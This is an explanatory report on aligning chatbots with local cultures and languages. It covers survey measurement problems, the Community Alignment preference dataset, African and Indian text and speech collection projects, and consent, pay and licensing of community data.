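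People can hold the same opinion for different reasons. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about accuracy and the second about public order, so they might disagree about a true report that could start a riot. The researchers therefore had participants rank the relevant values and then write a reply themselves.

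| Method | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed survey question | Agreement with a general statement | How the person would apply it in a particular situation |
| Choice between replies | The most acceptable reply on offer | The reason for the choice, and any better reply that was not on offer |
| Ranked values and a written reply | The person's own answer and stated reasons | Speed, and easy comparison between people |

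### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

Comparing survey answers across countries requires measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way everywhere. Researchers usually test it by assuming that each answer depends on an underlying value they can't observe:

answer = a + b × value + noise

For a question about the importance of God, "value" is how religious the person is. The number b is how much the answer rises with religiousness, and a is the baseline, which might be higher where politeness calls for a pious answer. Researchers estimate these numbers from the way answers to several related questions rise and fall together. They then check three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

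- Configural invariance: the same questions belong together in every country.
- Metric invariance: each question also has the same b in every country.
- Scalar invariance: each question also has the same a in every country.

Suppose people in two countries are equally religious, with an average value of 5, and b is 1 in both. If a is 0 in one country and 2 in the other, the average answers will be 5 and 7. A chart of those averages would show a religious difference that doesn't exist. Comparing national averages, as the Inglehart-Welzel map does, therefore requires at least approximate scalar invariance.

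Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that either of the map's axes describes a consistent set of values in the public. Welzel's two newer measures, secular and emancipative values, did better but still captured people's values imperfectly. None of these measures was very comparable across countries outside a few advanced post-industrial democracies. The distance between Nigeria and Sweden on the map may therefore be partly due to people understanding the questions differently.

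Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, points out that their test covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each. Sokolov tested the twelve questions behind Welzel's emancipative index in all ten zones, and the index failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one question was weakly or negatively related to the value it was supposed to measure. The exception was a group of three questions on whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, which passed a less strict test across all the countries in the survey. The questions on abortion and homosexuality are also among the map's ten items, so a developer can compare countries on those two with more confidence than on the map as a whole.

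In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart argue that their measures describe societies rather than individuals, and should be judged by how well they predict other features of a society. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) add in *Non-invariance?* that much of the apparent failure of measurement equivalence results from the arithmetic of fixed answer scales. If nearly everyone in a country rates the importance of God 10 out of 10, the answers hardly vary, so they can't rise and fall with answers to other questions, even if everyone understood the question. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong.

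Even under this defence, the measures may not be coherent at the individual level, and chatbots advise individuals. Answers that fail a strict test can still be useful, however. Bañez (2026), in *Shared and Divergent Value Structures in Southeast Asia*, found three fairly robust value dimensions across six countries, although individual questions contributed to them differently from country to country.

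### Translation, candour and the interviewer

Bad translation is the simplest way for a question to change its meaning. According to Good Authority, a political science site, 99 percent of the World Values Survey's respondents in Vietnam favoured military rule in 2001, but only a third did in the next round a few years later. *Monkeycage* (2014), a blog post that reproduces part of the same article, gives the likely reason: the English question asked about "having the army rule", but the Vietnamese version asked about "the role of the military". Many respondents may only have been saying that they approved of the army. Training a model on the 2001 answers would have taught it that almost everyone in Vietnam favoured military government.

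A second translator can catch such errors by translating the question back into English without seeing the original. It also helps to ask a few local people what they think the question means, because a literal translation can still mislead. In the family-planning survey, some women might take "using contraception" to mean only pills, while others might include traditional methods.

People may also understand a question but hide what they think. An Egyptian who rarely prays may not want to admit it to a stranger who looks devout. *Religiosity-of-Interviewer Effects* (Blaydes and Gillum, 2013) studied how veiled interviewers affected survey answers in Egypt. Another study, *Do I Look and Sound Religious?*, found that people reported greater religiosity to veiled women than to unveiled ones. The interviewers' own religious attitudes also affected the answers. These differences don't show which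 answers were honest, because people may exaggerate their faith to a veiled interviewer or play it down to an unveiled one.

The interviewer's sex can also affect answers. In Benstead's 2014 study of a face-to-face survey in Morocco, men expressed more egalitarian views to women than to other men. A team that sends only female interviewers to ask Nigerian husbands about contraception might therefore overestimate how egalitarian the husbands are. If it assigned male and female interviewers at random and recorded who conducted each interview, it could at least measure how much the answers depend on the interviewer.

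Another option is to send an interviewer people already know. They may confide in that person, but they may also care more about that person's opinion of them. In *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, Baseler and Chen (2026) randomly assigned small business owners in Uganda to a familiar or a new interviewer, and to a phone or an in-person interview. Neither the interviewer's familiarity nor the interview format made much difference to most answers, though socially desirable answers became significantly more common under some conditions.

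Refusals to answer are also hard to interpret. Many Moroccans took no position in Afrobarometer's survey. Some presumably had no opinion, and others may not have wanted to share one. People paid to compare chatbot replies on their own don't face an interviewer, but they may still choose the replies they think the company wants.

### What 15,000 people chose

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at Meta, is the largest comparison of people's choices with models' usual replies. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race.

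The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?", and prepared four replies to each. For three of the replies, they prompted Meta's model Llama 3.3 to express different values. Two took opposite sides, for example traditional and secular, and the third was balanced. The fourth was Llama's ordinary reply. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and the researchers dropped a few requests that made little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person saw 20 requests and chose a favourite reply to each.

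About 70 percent of the requests tested one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional or survival-minded one 0. A person's position on each axis was their average score. People in every country were spread widely around the middle, with substantial numbers in all four quadrants. Results were also similar across the five countries, even though the same axes separate countries on the World Values Survey. The researchers suggest this is because the requests were ordinary and mostly non-political, whereas the survey includes questions about God and abortion.

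Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. Its judgements matched the researchers' labels 80 to 91 percent of the time. In English, nearly all the models were in the secular, self-expressive quadrant, and their scores matched those of only 41 percent of people. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

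The 41 percent figure counts everyone who scored, on both axes, at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on that axis, so people who were more secular than every model counted as matches. The other 59 percent did not necessarily dislike the models' replies. People chose Llama's ordinary reply 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The main analysis left these choices out because the ordinary reply usually gave people a second secular or self-expressive option. The 41 percent figure is good evidence that models cover a narrow range of values, but it does not measure how many users are satisfied.

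### Choices that people never get

That narrow range also limits what developers can learn from preference data. Suppose a bereaved woman in Accra wants a chatbot to offer a prayer, but all four replies recommend time, friends and counselling. She picks the warmest one, and the dataset records that she preferred a secular reply. Adding a thousand raters like her would make that preference look more certain without showing that they wanted a prayer.

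Developers usually produce the options by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Each attempt is independent of the others. If a model gives a traditional reply with probability p, the chance that at least one of four replies is traditional is:

1 − (1 − p)⁴

With p = 0.04, that is about 15 percent, which matches the average Zhang and colleagues found for traditional values. At this value of p, a developer would need about 23 independent replies to have a 60 percent chance of getting at least one traditional reply, and few raters would read 23 replies carefully. More randomness does not reliably help, because it can change the wording without changing the values. Using several models helps little if their replies all tend to express the same values.

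The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. It works like this:

1. The developer gives a single model the user's request and tells it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values".
2. The model writes all four in one go. When it starts the second, it has already written the first, so it can avoid repeating the same outlook.
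3. A program separates the replies and shows them to a rater.
4. The rater chooses one, and the developer stores it with the three rejected replies for training.

The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, even though the instruction mentions neither religion nor the map. The share with at least one reply expressing survival values rose from 30 to 53 percent. Two in five sets still had no traditional reply, which would leave many people without the option they wanted.

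To test whether the wider choice helps a model learn, the researchers prepared three sets of replies to the opening requests in PRISM. GPT-4o then acted as a rater who always prefers one kind of value. The table covers the larger of two Llama models and shows how often GPT-4o preferred its replies after direct preference optimisation to its replies before. A score of 50 percent means that training made no difference.

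| Value the rater prefers | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, negatively correlated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

For three of the four values, one model that deliberately varied its replies worked far better than 21 models that did not. The gain for secular values was smaller. However, when the researchers gave the smaller Llama ten examples of survival-minded choices instead of training it, it scored 49.4 percent with PRISM's original replies but only 42.8 percent with negatively correlated ones. The rater was a machine with a single, consistent preference. Real people are less consistent, so these results show that a model can learn from a wider choice of replies, but not how well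 it would learn from people.

### The released comparisons

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so users of the dataset can see how much the raters disagreed. For 44 percent of the comparisons, raters explained their choice in writing. In each conversation, the first set of four replies includes one ordinary Llama reply, and the later sets contain only negatively correlated replies.

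These raters are a different group from the 15,000 people in the survey and represent their countries less well. Of the 1,192 Indians, 69 percent were men, 74 percent were under 35 and 82 percent had completed post-secondary education. The researchers also selected groups of 775 Indians and 575 Brazilians, balanced only by age, gender and ethnicity. For India, "ethnicity" meant Indo-Aryan, Dravidian or other, so the balancing ignored caste and religion. Indians could work in Hindi or English, but not in other languages such as Tamil.

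India and Brazil are the only Global South countries in the dataset, and it has no raters from Africa, the Middle East or Southeast Asia. The researchers also chose the two map axes in advance for their main tests. They based this choice on an earlier study in which about 200 people in each country judged sample replies and wrote their own. The results suggested that those axes mattered, but the samples were not representative and may have missed other values. The instruction for negatively correlated sampling asks only for "diverse values", so the method is not tied to the axes. But the range of replies still depends on what Llama, an American model, generates, so a Pentecostal in Recife who wants a religious reply can choose only among the religious replies it produces.

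### Who writes the instructions

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, is an early example of raters applying a foreign company's rules. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the two largest nationalities among the labellers who answered OpenAI's survey about their backgrounds. But OpenAI wrote the labellers' instructions, which were to judge whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless. Labellers who followed these instructions were helping to record OpenAI's idea of a good reply, whether or not they agreed with it.

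Community Alignment, by contrast, asked raters for their personal opinions and instructed them, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." That makes the choices better evidence of the raters' own values, but Meta set other limits. The instructions were in English, and raters had to write their explanations in English so that auditors could check them, which excluded people who don't speak English. The preset prompts, the only ones that many people judged in common, were meant to avoid a list of topics that included politics, physical health and human rights, so they were not meant to cover contraception. Raters could bring up such subjects in their own prompts.

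*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* provides more recent evidence that the wording matters. The same participants were instructed to give their own values and the values they believed their community held, and the two sets of answers were similar but not identical. Answers about the community may repeat stereotypes or lag behind changes in opinion, while personal answers can miss expectations that a user has to live with. The family-planning chatbot needs both kinds of answers, since a woman may approve of contraception and still need to know how her mother-in-law will react.

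Anyone who publishes preference data should include the full instructions given to raters, since these can affect their choices. A stronger safeguard is to have local people draft a second set of instructions and give the same raters both the local and the company version. If their choices differ, the developer can see how much the company's instructions influenced the "local preference".

### Turning culture into variables

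Some social scientists object to the whole approach. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that developers treat culture as data points sorted by nationality, religion or survey score. In the researchers' view, developers never define a culturally suitable reply, so the model and the benchmark determine in practice what counts as one. People also continually remake culture in their dealings with one another, while a dataset records it only as it was when the data were collected.

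Their alternative draws on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used the term "thick description" for accounts that include what an action means to the people involved. Geertz's example was a twitch and a wink, which involve the same eyelid movement, though only the wink is a message. Similarly, a wife who says "my husband knows best" may be stating a belief, being polite in front of a nurse or making a bitter joke, and a survey form would record agreement in all three cases.

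Orlowski and colleagues set three conditions for cultural alignment. The model must have a representation of a specific cultural setting, be able to express layers of meaning, and reply in ways that fit the intent and context of the user's request. They conclude that alignment is a property of individual conversations, not of a model as a whole, so a score of 90 percent on a culture test doesn't show that a model has understood anyone. They want developers to observe how people use chatbots in real life and to revise replies with users from different cultures.

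The criticism is right about what a single number leaves out, and the weak link between questionnaires and concrete situations supports it. But the essay does not test its alternative, and close observation also has limits. An ethnographer who spends a year in one clinic in Kano can explain what a polite refusal means there but can't say how many Nigerians share a patient's view. The ethnographer also chooses what to write down and may misunderstand it.

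Interviews and local authorship can add much of what the numbers leave out, but they don't replace the numbers. The participants in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* picked the situations they considered realistic, important and distinctive in their own culture. Compared with the four-country average, Singaporeans more often chose religion and politics, and Chinese participants more often chose family and social interaction. The participants also wrote what people in their community should do or avoid, but they chose from questions that the researchers and their models had already filtered.

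The family-planning team could also interview nurses and patients before writing any questions. Local writers could use the interviews to write replies, including ones a model would be unlikely to generate, such as advice to talk first to a sympathetic aunt. A larger group of women could then choose among the replies, and the team could ask some of them what they meant. Besides counting how many women prefer each reply, the team could learn from these follow-up interviews whether a woman who says "I would ask my husband" wants his advice or is afraid of him.

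## Collecting local text and speech, and agreeing who controls it

The family-planning team could get a few thousand replies from local writers, but training a model to advise women in fluent Hausa takes far more material. Developers can collect existing material from the web, archives and broadcasts, pay people to write new text, or record people speaking. These sources differ in how much they yield, what they cost and whose words they contain. Whoever collects the material also has to settle who may use it and for what.

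### Web pages

Web text is the cheapest source because it is already published, but most African languages have very little of it. AfirkaLLM, a University of Pretoria project that builds datasets and models for 40 African languages, started with the Common Crawl archive. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports that only 0.057 percent of the archive's pages are in an African language. The archive recognises just 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

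Some of the missing text is already in the archive under the wrong label. Developers select pages by language using a program's guess, so a developer looking for Hausa never sees a Hausa page labelled as Arabic. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested how well such programs work. More than eighty people labelled web text in languages they knew, which produced 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects. GlotLID, the program with the widest coverage, had an F1 score of 0.97 on a standard set of professional translations but 0.69 on the web text, counting only languages it covers.

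The AfirkaLLM team writes that the biggest general-purpose AI models score about 24 points lower than specialised programs on this test. That gap comes from African languages in six test sets combined, where GlotLID scored 0.91 and GPT-5 scored 0.67. One of the six is made up of Bible passages, and GlotLID's training text for many small languages came mainly from the Bible, so its lead may be smaller on ordinary web pages. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.

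Common Crawl had never collected many other pages. To help its crawler find them, 85 contributors in 19 countries chose 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points. The crawl in late 2025 collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains and added 343,000 pages in African languages. Setswana pages increased by 279 percent and Luganda pages by 160 percent. If the two page totals cover the same sites, only about one page in 84 was in an African language, presumably because many African websites publish mainly in English or French.

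The team kept a page only if two programs, GlotLID and AfroLID, agreed on its language, which reduced a shortlist of 892,000 pages to 109,062. This keeps out a lot of junk but also discards good pages whenever the weaker program makes a mistake. On the web text in CommonLID, AfroLID's F1 was only 0.44 for the languages it covers.

Most of AfirkaLLM's corpus came from existing open collections, such as FineWeb-2 and Wikipedia. After removing very short documents and exact duplicates, the team had 16.5 million documents with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Pages from the enlarged crawl make up less than 1 percent of those documents. Better labelling and crawling can help particular languages a great deal, but so far they have added little to the total.

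The text is also spread very unevenly across languages. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of the total. Swahili's share is 18.8 percent, which leaves roughly 30 percent for Afrikaans, the first language of only about seven million people. Another 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each, and 86 of those have fewer than ten thousand, about the length of a short story.

For the smallest languages, much of the available text is religious. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues mention one Bible collection that covers more than 1,000 languages, and cite evidence that GlotLID tends to favour religious text when it sorts web pages. A model trained on such text learns how translated scripture discusses marriage and childbirth, which may be very different from how even devout speakers of the language discuss them.

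Projects in Spanish and Portuguese have much more text to start with. Latam-GPT, a regional model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, gathered more than eight terabytes of text on a reported budget of about $550,000 and launched its first version in February 2026. At roughly four bytes per token, eight terabytes is about two trillion tokens before filtering, or a hundred times AfirkaLLM's collection. AfirkaLLM had its corpus by October 2026 but was still looking for contributors. Latam-GPT's harder problem is that Spanish text about Quechua or Guaraní speakers is often written by outsiders, which a larger corpus does not solve.

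### Archives and broadcasts

Archives contain newspapers, court records and letters that web crawlers cannot reach. Scanning them is slow, and software that converts the images to text makes mistakes with faded print and with letters such as the Hausa ɓ and ɗ. Archives also overrepresent people who dealt with the state in its own language. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) attribute the shortage of African data largely to historical policies that favoured foreign languages. A complete scan of a Nigerian ministry's files might therefore add a lot of English and very little Hausa.

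Radio stations often have both the recording and the script of a broadcast, so developers can match the two without paying anyone to transcribe. This can yield a lot of data. Shrutilipi, a collection drawn from Indian radio news, has 6,457 hours of speech in 12 languages, making it the fourth largest of 21 Indian speech collections that *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares. Errors occur when a presenter departs from the script or the software matches a sentence to the wrong stretch of audio.

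News broadcasts mostly feature trained presenters reading editor-approved scripts in a standard form of the language. A bulletin about contraception will include the minister's announcement but not the arguments families have about it at home. Phone-in programmes are closer to ordinary conversation, but callers agreed only to speak on the radio. The station that owns the recording may not be able to trace them to ask permission to train a chatbot on their speech.

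### Commissioned writing and translation

Paying people to write gives a developer the most control over the subject, but it costs the most per word. If writers charge 10 US cents a word, ten thousand replies of 150 words each would cost $150,000, which is affordable for fine-tuning. A billion words would cost $100 million, which is unrealistic for a pretraining corpus. Commissioned text also over-represents educated people who write the standard language confidently, and a hurried writer may paste in a chatbot's answer.

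Funders can keep costs down by paying for particular uses. Whitehead (2026) reports in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* that the programme's projects serve health, farming and justice, and include dialects and sign languages.

Translation is quicker than original writing because the original writer has already chosen the subject, the people in the story and the advice that seems sensible. This is also a weakness, because the translation keeps that writer's assumptions. For example, an American advice column might tell a reader, "You're eighteen, so it's your decision." A translator can put this into perfect Hausa, but the sentence still assumes that parents lose their authority when a child turns eighteen. A Hausa-speaking columnist might have started with what the reader's father and uncles think.

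Translators sometimes have to add values that the source leaves out. English uses "you" for everyone, while Yoruba has one form for a friend or a younger person and a more respectful one for an elder. Someone translating a dialogue between a nurse and a patient therefore has to decide whether each should use the respectful form. If hundreds of translators follow the same rule from a client, a model trained on their translations will learn that rule as if it were Yoruba custom.

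### Recorded speech

Many people speak a language that they rarely or never write, so recordings can reach them when web pages and commissioned writing can't. Someone usually has to transcribe at least part of the speech before a model can learn to turn it into text. Researchers measure the result by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

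CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* compiles experiments on how this rate changes with the amount of transcribed speech. The researchers further trained existing speech models: Whisper, Wav2Vec-BERT and MMS.

| Language | Model | Hours of speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper | 100 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper | 200 | 9.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | Wav2Vec-BERT | 250 | 10.9% |
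| Kinyarwanda | Wav2Vec-BERT | 500 | 9.6% |
| Swahili | Wav2Vec-BERT | 200 | 9.7% |
| Swahili | Wav2Vec-BERT | 400 | 8.8% |
| Zulu | Wav2Vec-BERT | 250 | 16.3% |
| Kikuyu | Wav2Vec-BERT | about 140 | 25.2% |
| Fulani | MMS | 120 | 40% |

CLEAR Global fitted a curve to its full set of results and found that each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by 19.2 percent. In symbols, where a is a constant:

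error rate = a × hours^(−0.31)

On this curve, halving the error rate takes about 9.5 times as much speech. CLEAR Global presents the curve only as an illustration. The curve looks optimistic for languages that already have a few hundred hours of speech, since in the table, doubling the hours for Kinyarwanda or Swahili cut the error rate by only 10 to 12 percent.

Careless transcription can be a bigger problem than a shortage of recordings. Some of the Kikuyu recordings had no transcript, and the transcripts stored letters such as ũ in two ways, so a computer treated identical words as different ones. The Fulani data was also noisy. A project with 140 hours of poorly transcribed speech may gain more from correcting the transcripts than from recording another 140 hours.

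The cost of collecting speech varies widely. African Next Voices recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa with a reported grant of $2.2 million, or about $240 an hour. At that price, recording 200 hours in each of Africa's roughly 2,300 languages would cost about $110 million. The real figure would be higher, since small languages often lack trained transcribers and an agreed spelling. CLEAR Global concludes that existing datasets and current investment are unlikely to be enough for most of these languages.

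### Project Vaani's districts

India's Project Vaani is one of the largest attempts to record ordinary speech. The Indian Institute of Science and ARTPARK, a technology park based at the institute, run it with Google. Karya, one of the project's contractors, says on its *Project Vaani* page that the goal is to record more than 150,000 hours of speech from about a million people in 773 districts.

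Earlier Indian projects mostly started from the 22 languages that the constitution recognises and recruited speakers of each. Vaani starts from places, as Pulikodan and colleagues explain:

1. The organisers choose districts that together cover many of the languages in the census and many parts of the country.
2. Local coordinators recruit at least 800 people in each district. They balance men and women, spread ages evenly from 20 to 70, and look for a mixture of education and income.
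3. Identity documents confirm that each person is native to the local postcode.
4. Participants look at photographs, some of them taken in their own district, and say whatever comes to mind in the language they speak at home. Nobody contributes more than 15 minutes.
5. People from the same district transcribe 5 to 10 percent of the speech.

Vaani's coordinators recruit people before finding out which languages they use, so the project can record languages that nobody listed in advance. A project that samples by language would miss speakers of unlisted languages, and it could fill its whole Hindi quota in Delhi without recording how people speak Hindi in Bihar. Vaani's recordings cover 105 languages, while none of the other open Indian collections in the researchers' comparison covers more than 23. Using pictures as prompts also lets people take part if they can't read or if their language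 has no script.

The researchers trained separate models on Hindi from nine states to test whether place matters within a language. Each model tended to do better on speech from nearby states than from distant ones. The label "Hindi" therefore hides regional differences that matter even for a basic task like transcribing speech.

Sampling by district has gaps too. The rule about natives excludes migrants, so a Bihari builder who has spent ten years in Bengaluru would not count as a speaker there. Coordinators recruit people to fill quotas instead of selecting them at random. The organisers also collected each speaker's age, education and economic status, but they do not list these among the fields for public release. They do not list caste or religion among the fields collected or released, so later users can check whether the data covers a district but not whether it includes Dalits or Muslims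 from that district.

The project is about a fifth of the way to its goal. By March 2026 it had released 31,255 hours of recordings from 158,441 people in 165 districts, with transcripts for 2,043 hours. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) describes a speech model trained on 29,912 hours of these recordings without transcripts. According to one headline in Project Vaani's *Media Coverage*, Google granted the Indian Institute of Science 8 crore rupees (80 million, or about $1 million at the time). If that grant had paid for everything, each hour would have cost about $31, but the project probably had other funding too.

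### Local language without local values

Vaani recorded people describing photographs, which were not allowed to show recognisable people. The organisers chose pictures partly because people are less likely to give socially acceptable answers when describing them than in conversation. That makes sense for collecting speech, but it also steers speakers away from subjects that would reveal their values. A description of a market stall, a temple or a flooded road would help a model learn the speaker's accent and vocabulary, though it would rarely show whether she thinks a widow should remarry.

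Text that local people write can have the same limitation. Football reports, weather forecasts and phone advertisements teach a model a lot of Swahili but little about what Kenyans think is right. Web pages in a small language may also be machine translations from English, and even original pages overrepresent those who run websites, such as broadcasters, churches and companies.

Developers who want better test scores also have a reason to add foreign material. Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found in *Lugha-Llama* that models performed substantially better in African languages when trained on both African-language text and English educational text. This benefits a student who needs help with chemistry, but the English text may contain foreign assumptions about families and schools, which the model can then express in Swahili.

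The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI) makes a similar point in its framework for a "minimum viable dataset", released in July 2026. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* says that "Translation is not representation." The framework is for working out what a language needs to take part in AI, and it combines technical readiness, cultural representation and community governance. Communities assess what they already have and choose a goal, such as making the language searchable, building translation tools or supporting more advanced AI. They then work out what data that goal requires.

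This approach is more useful than a single target for every language, because a community that wants a dictionary app doesn't need billions of tokens. Its weak point is that a language's speakers may not form a single community. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, who may not agree on a goal or on who should set it. CODI's next step is to turn the framework into a practical toolkit, which will have to deal with such disagreements.

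A much larger effort began in September 2026, when the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. According to the Associated Press's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026), the coalition aims to reach more than three billion people over five years, mainly by coordinating existing work. To illustrate the problem, the foundation describes a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken, which a model might translate as "thrown away water".

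Better language data could prevent that mistake and might save her life, but it would not settle whether the model should tell her to consult her husband before going to hospital.

### Consent and pay

A woman who records her voice "for AI research" has little idea what she is agreeing to. The recording could help a clinic's phone line understand her dialect, or it could help someone clone her voice. A better consent form would list each use and let her accept or refuse each one. It would also specify who will hold the recording, whether companies may buy it, and how she can withdraw.

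Vaani's organisers check that every speaker has a consent form and treat a missing form as a critical fault. They also remove personal information and replace names with codes, but they acknowledge that someone could use the recordings to clone or impersonate a speaker's voice. Speech is hard to anonymise, especially when a dataset also gives the speaker's postcode, gender and history of residence.

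Individual consent does not cover everything people say. A singer can agree to share her voice, but others in her community may object if the song belongs to a ceremony outsiders are not supposed to hear. A patient's account of her marriage also describes her husband, who has not consented. Local reviewers can spot such material before release, but they also need the power to withhold it.

Payment can be unfair even when the hourly rate looks reasonable. Vaani rejects a contractor's whole batch of audio if more than 10 percent of it breaks the rules. This protects quality, but such contracts should also guarantee payment to speakers whose own recordings were fine. The method of payment matters too. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* reports that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, paid workers only through a US bank account or in Amazon gift cards.

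Projects can reward contributors with authorship instead of money. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues offered authorship of their paper to everyone who labelled at least 100 documents, or all the available documents in languages that had fewer. That suited the contributors, who mostly worked in language technology, but a farmer who describes photographs for 15 minutes would probably prefer money.

Sharing later profits with individual speakers may give each of them very little. If a company paid $1 million for Vaani's recordings and the organisers divided it equally among the speakers, each would get $6.31, and finding them all could cost more than the $1 million. A fund that paid for more recordings, local jobs or a clinic's phone service might do more good. It would need trustees whom the speakers could replace.

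### An open licence and two community licences

Speakers consent to what a collector may do, but the dataset's licence determines what everyone else may do with it. The *Vaani* listing on AIKosh, the Indian government's data portal, gives the licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit the source.

Community licences are meant to leave some control with the people the data came from. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote one of the best known, although few definitions of the Global South include New Zealand. The licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori idea of guardianship, and treats Te Hiku as the data's guardian rather than its owner. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria developed for African datasets, is closer to an open licence but sets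 different terms for users in rich and poor countries.

| | CC BY 4.0 | Kaitiakitanga licence | Nwulite Obodo licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | Anyone | People who get the guardians' permission | Anyone who accepts the terms that apply to them |
| Commercial use | Free | Only if the guardians agree | Broadly free for users in developing countries, while users in rich countries must share benefits |
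| Main aim | Wide use with credit to the source | Māori control, with benefits returning to Māori | Wide use in Africa, with a return from richer users |

The open licence, CC BY 4.0, is easy to understand and lets a student in Kano use the data without asking anyone. But it conflicts with consent limited to specific uses. If a woman agrees to let her voice be used only for speech recognition, the licence does not hold others to that limit. It does not affect her privacy rights, so she might still have a legal claim against someone who cloned her voice, but she would have to discover the clone and find a lawyer.

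Te Hiku's approach gives the strongest control, and it works best when a recognised body can speak for the community. Many languages have no such body. If a Nigerian ministry became the guardian of Hausa, speakers in Niger would have no say, and neither would Nigerians who distrust the ministry. Developers would also have to negotiate separately with each language's guardians.

The Nwulite Obodo licence avoids much of that negotiation by setting terms in advance. But it divides users by country, which brings back the problem with the label "Global South". A rich bank in São Paulo could get easier terms than a small Somali-run charity in Minneapolis. Lelapa AI, a South African company, has developed another approach, the Esethu Framework. *The AI Industry Has a Compute Problem* (Shikwambane, 2026) describes it as a governance model for building sustainable language datasets.

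A licence can be enforced only if someone notices when a company breaks it. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including some in Māori. A guardian can withhold its own recordings, but it can't easily control recordings of the language that other people have put online.

### Withdrawal after training

If a speaker withdraws before training, the organisers can delete her files and publish a new version of the dataset. They can ask people who downloaded the old version to delete it, but the CC BY 4.0 licence is irrevocable for users who follow its terms. Whole datasets can also become unavailable. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues mention that researchers may no longer use the large multilingual collection JW300 or a set of Twitter posts.

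After training, deleting the files does not change the model. An engineer can't find her recording in the model and erase it, because millions of other recordings have adjusted the same internal numbers. The developer has three main options:

- Retrain from a version of the model saved before it saw her recording. This removes its influence, but it can be extremely expensive.
- Use an "unlearning" method, which adjusts the model so that it behaves more as if it had never seen the recording. This is cheaper, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.
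- Leave the model as it is and exclude the recording from the next one.

None of these affects copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A consent form that promises withdrawal "at any time" is therefore misleading unless it explains what happens after training. An honest form would set a withdrawal deadline before each training run and say that later requests apply only to future models.

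Developers can also plan for the withdrawal of data. With the community add-ons that Varshney proposes, a developer could delete or retrain one add-on without rebuilding the main model. Good records are essential with or without add-ons. AfirkaLLM records the licence and origin of every source in its collection, so the team could find and remove a source if its owner changed the terms.

### Ownership and access

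Consent, pay and a right to withdraw protect people who supply data, but they don't give those people a role in building anything. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* argues that inclusion usually stops short of that role. Labelling teaches few technical skills and offers little chance of promotion. Opening research offices abroad may not change much either. A 2020 study cited in the article found that four American technology companies had 68 percent of their AI labs outside the United States but 68 percent of their AI staff inside it.

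The article quotes Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, objecting to the role that outsiders often offer them: "Masakhane are not just annotators or translators. We are researchers." The article recommends that governments treat AI as some once treated steel and electronics. South Korea, for example, supported new industries at home until they could compete abroad. A government could similarly invest in AI education and local model development, and limit how much foreign companies control or earn. The article acknowledges that this can fail without enough skilled people and capable institutions, and that its authors were all working at North American institutions when they wrote it.

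The argument is convincing about data work, but owning a dataset gives its owners little power if they have no computers to train models on and no influence over the finished model. A licence lets them refuse use of the data or charge for it, but this gives them less leverage if a developer can find a substitute.

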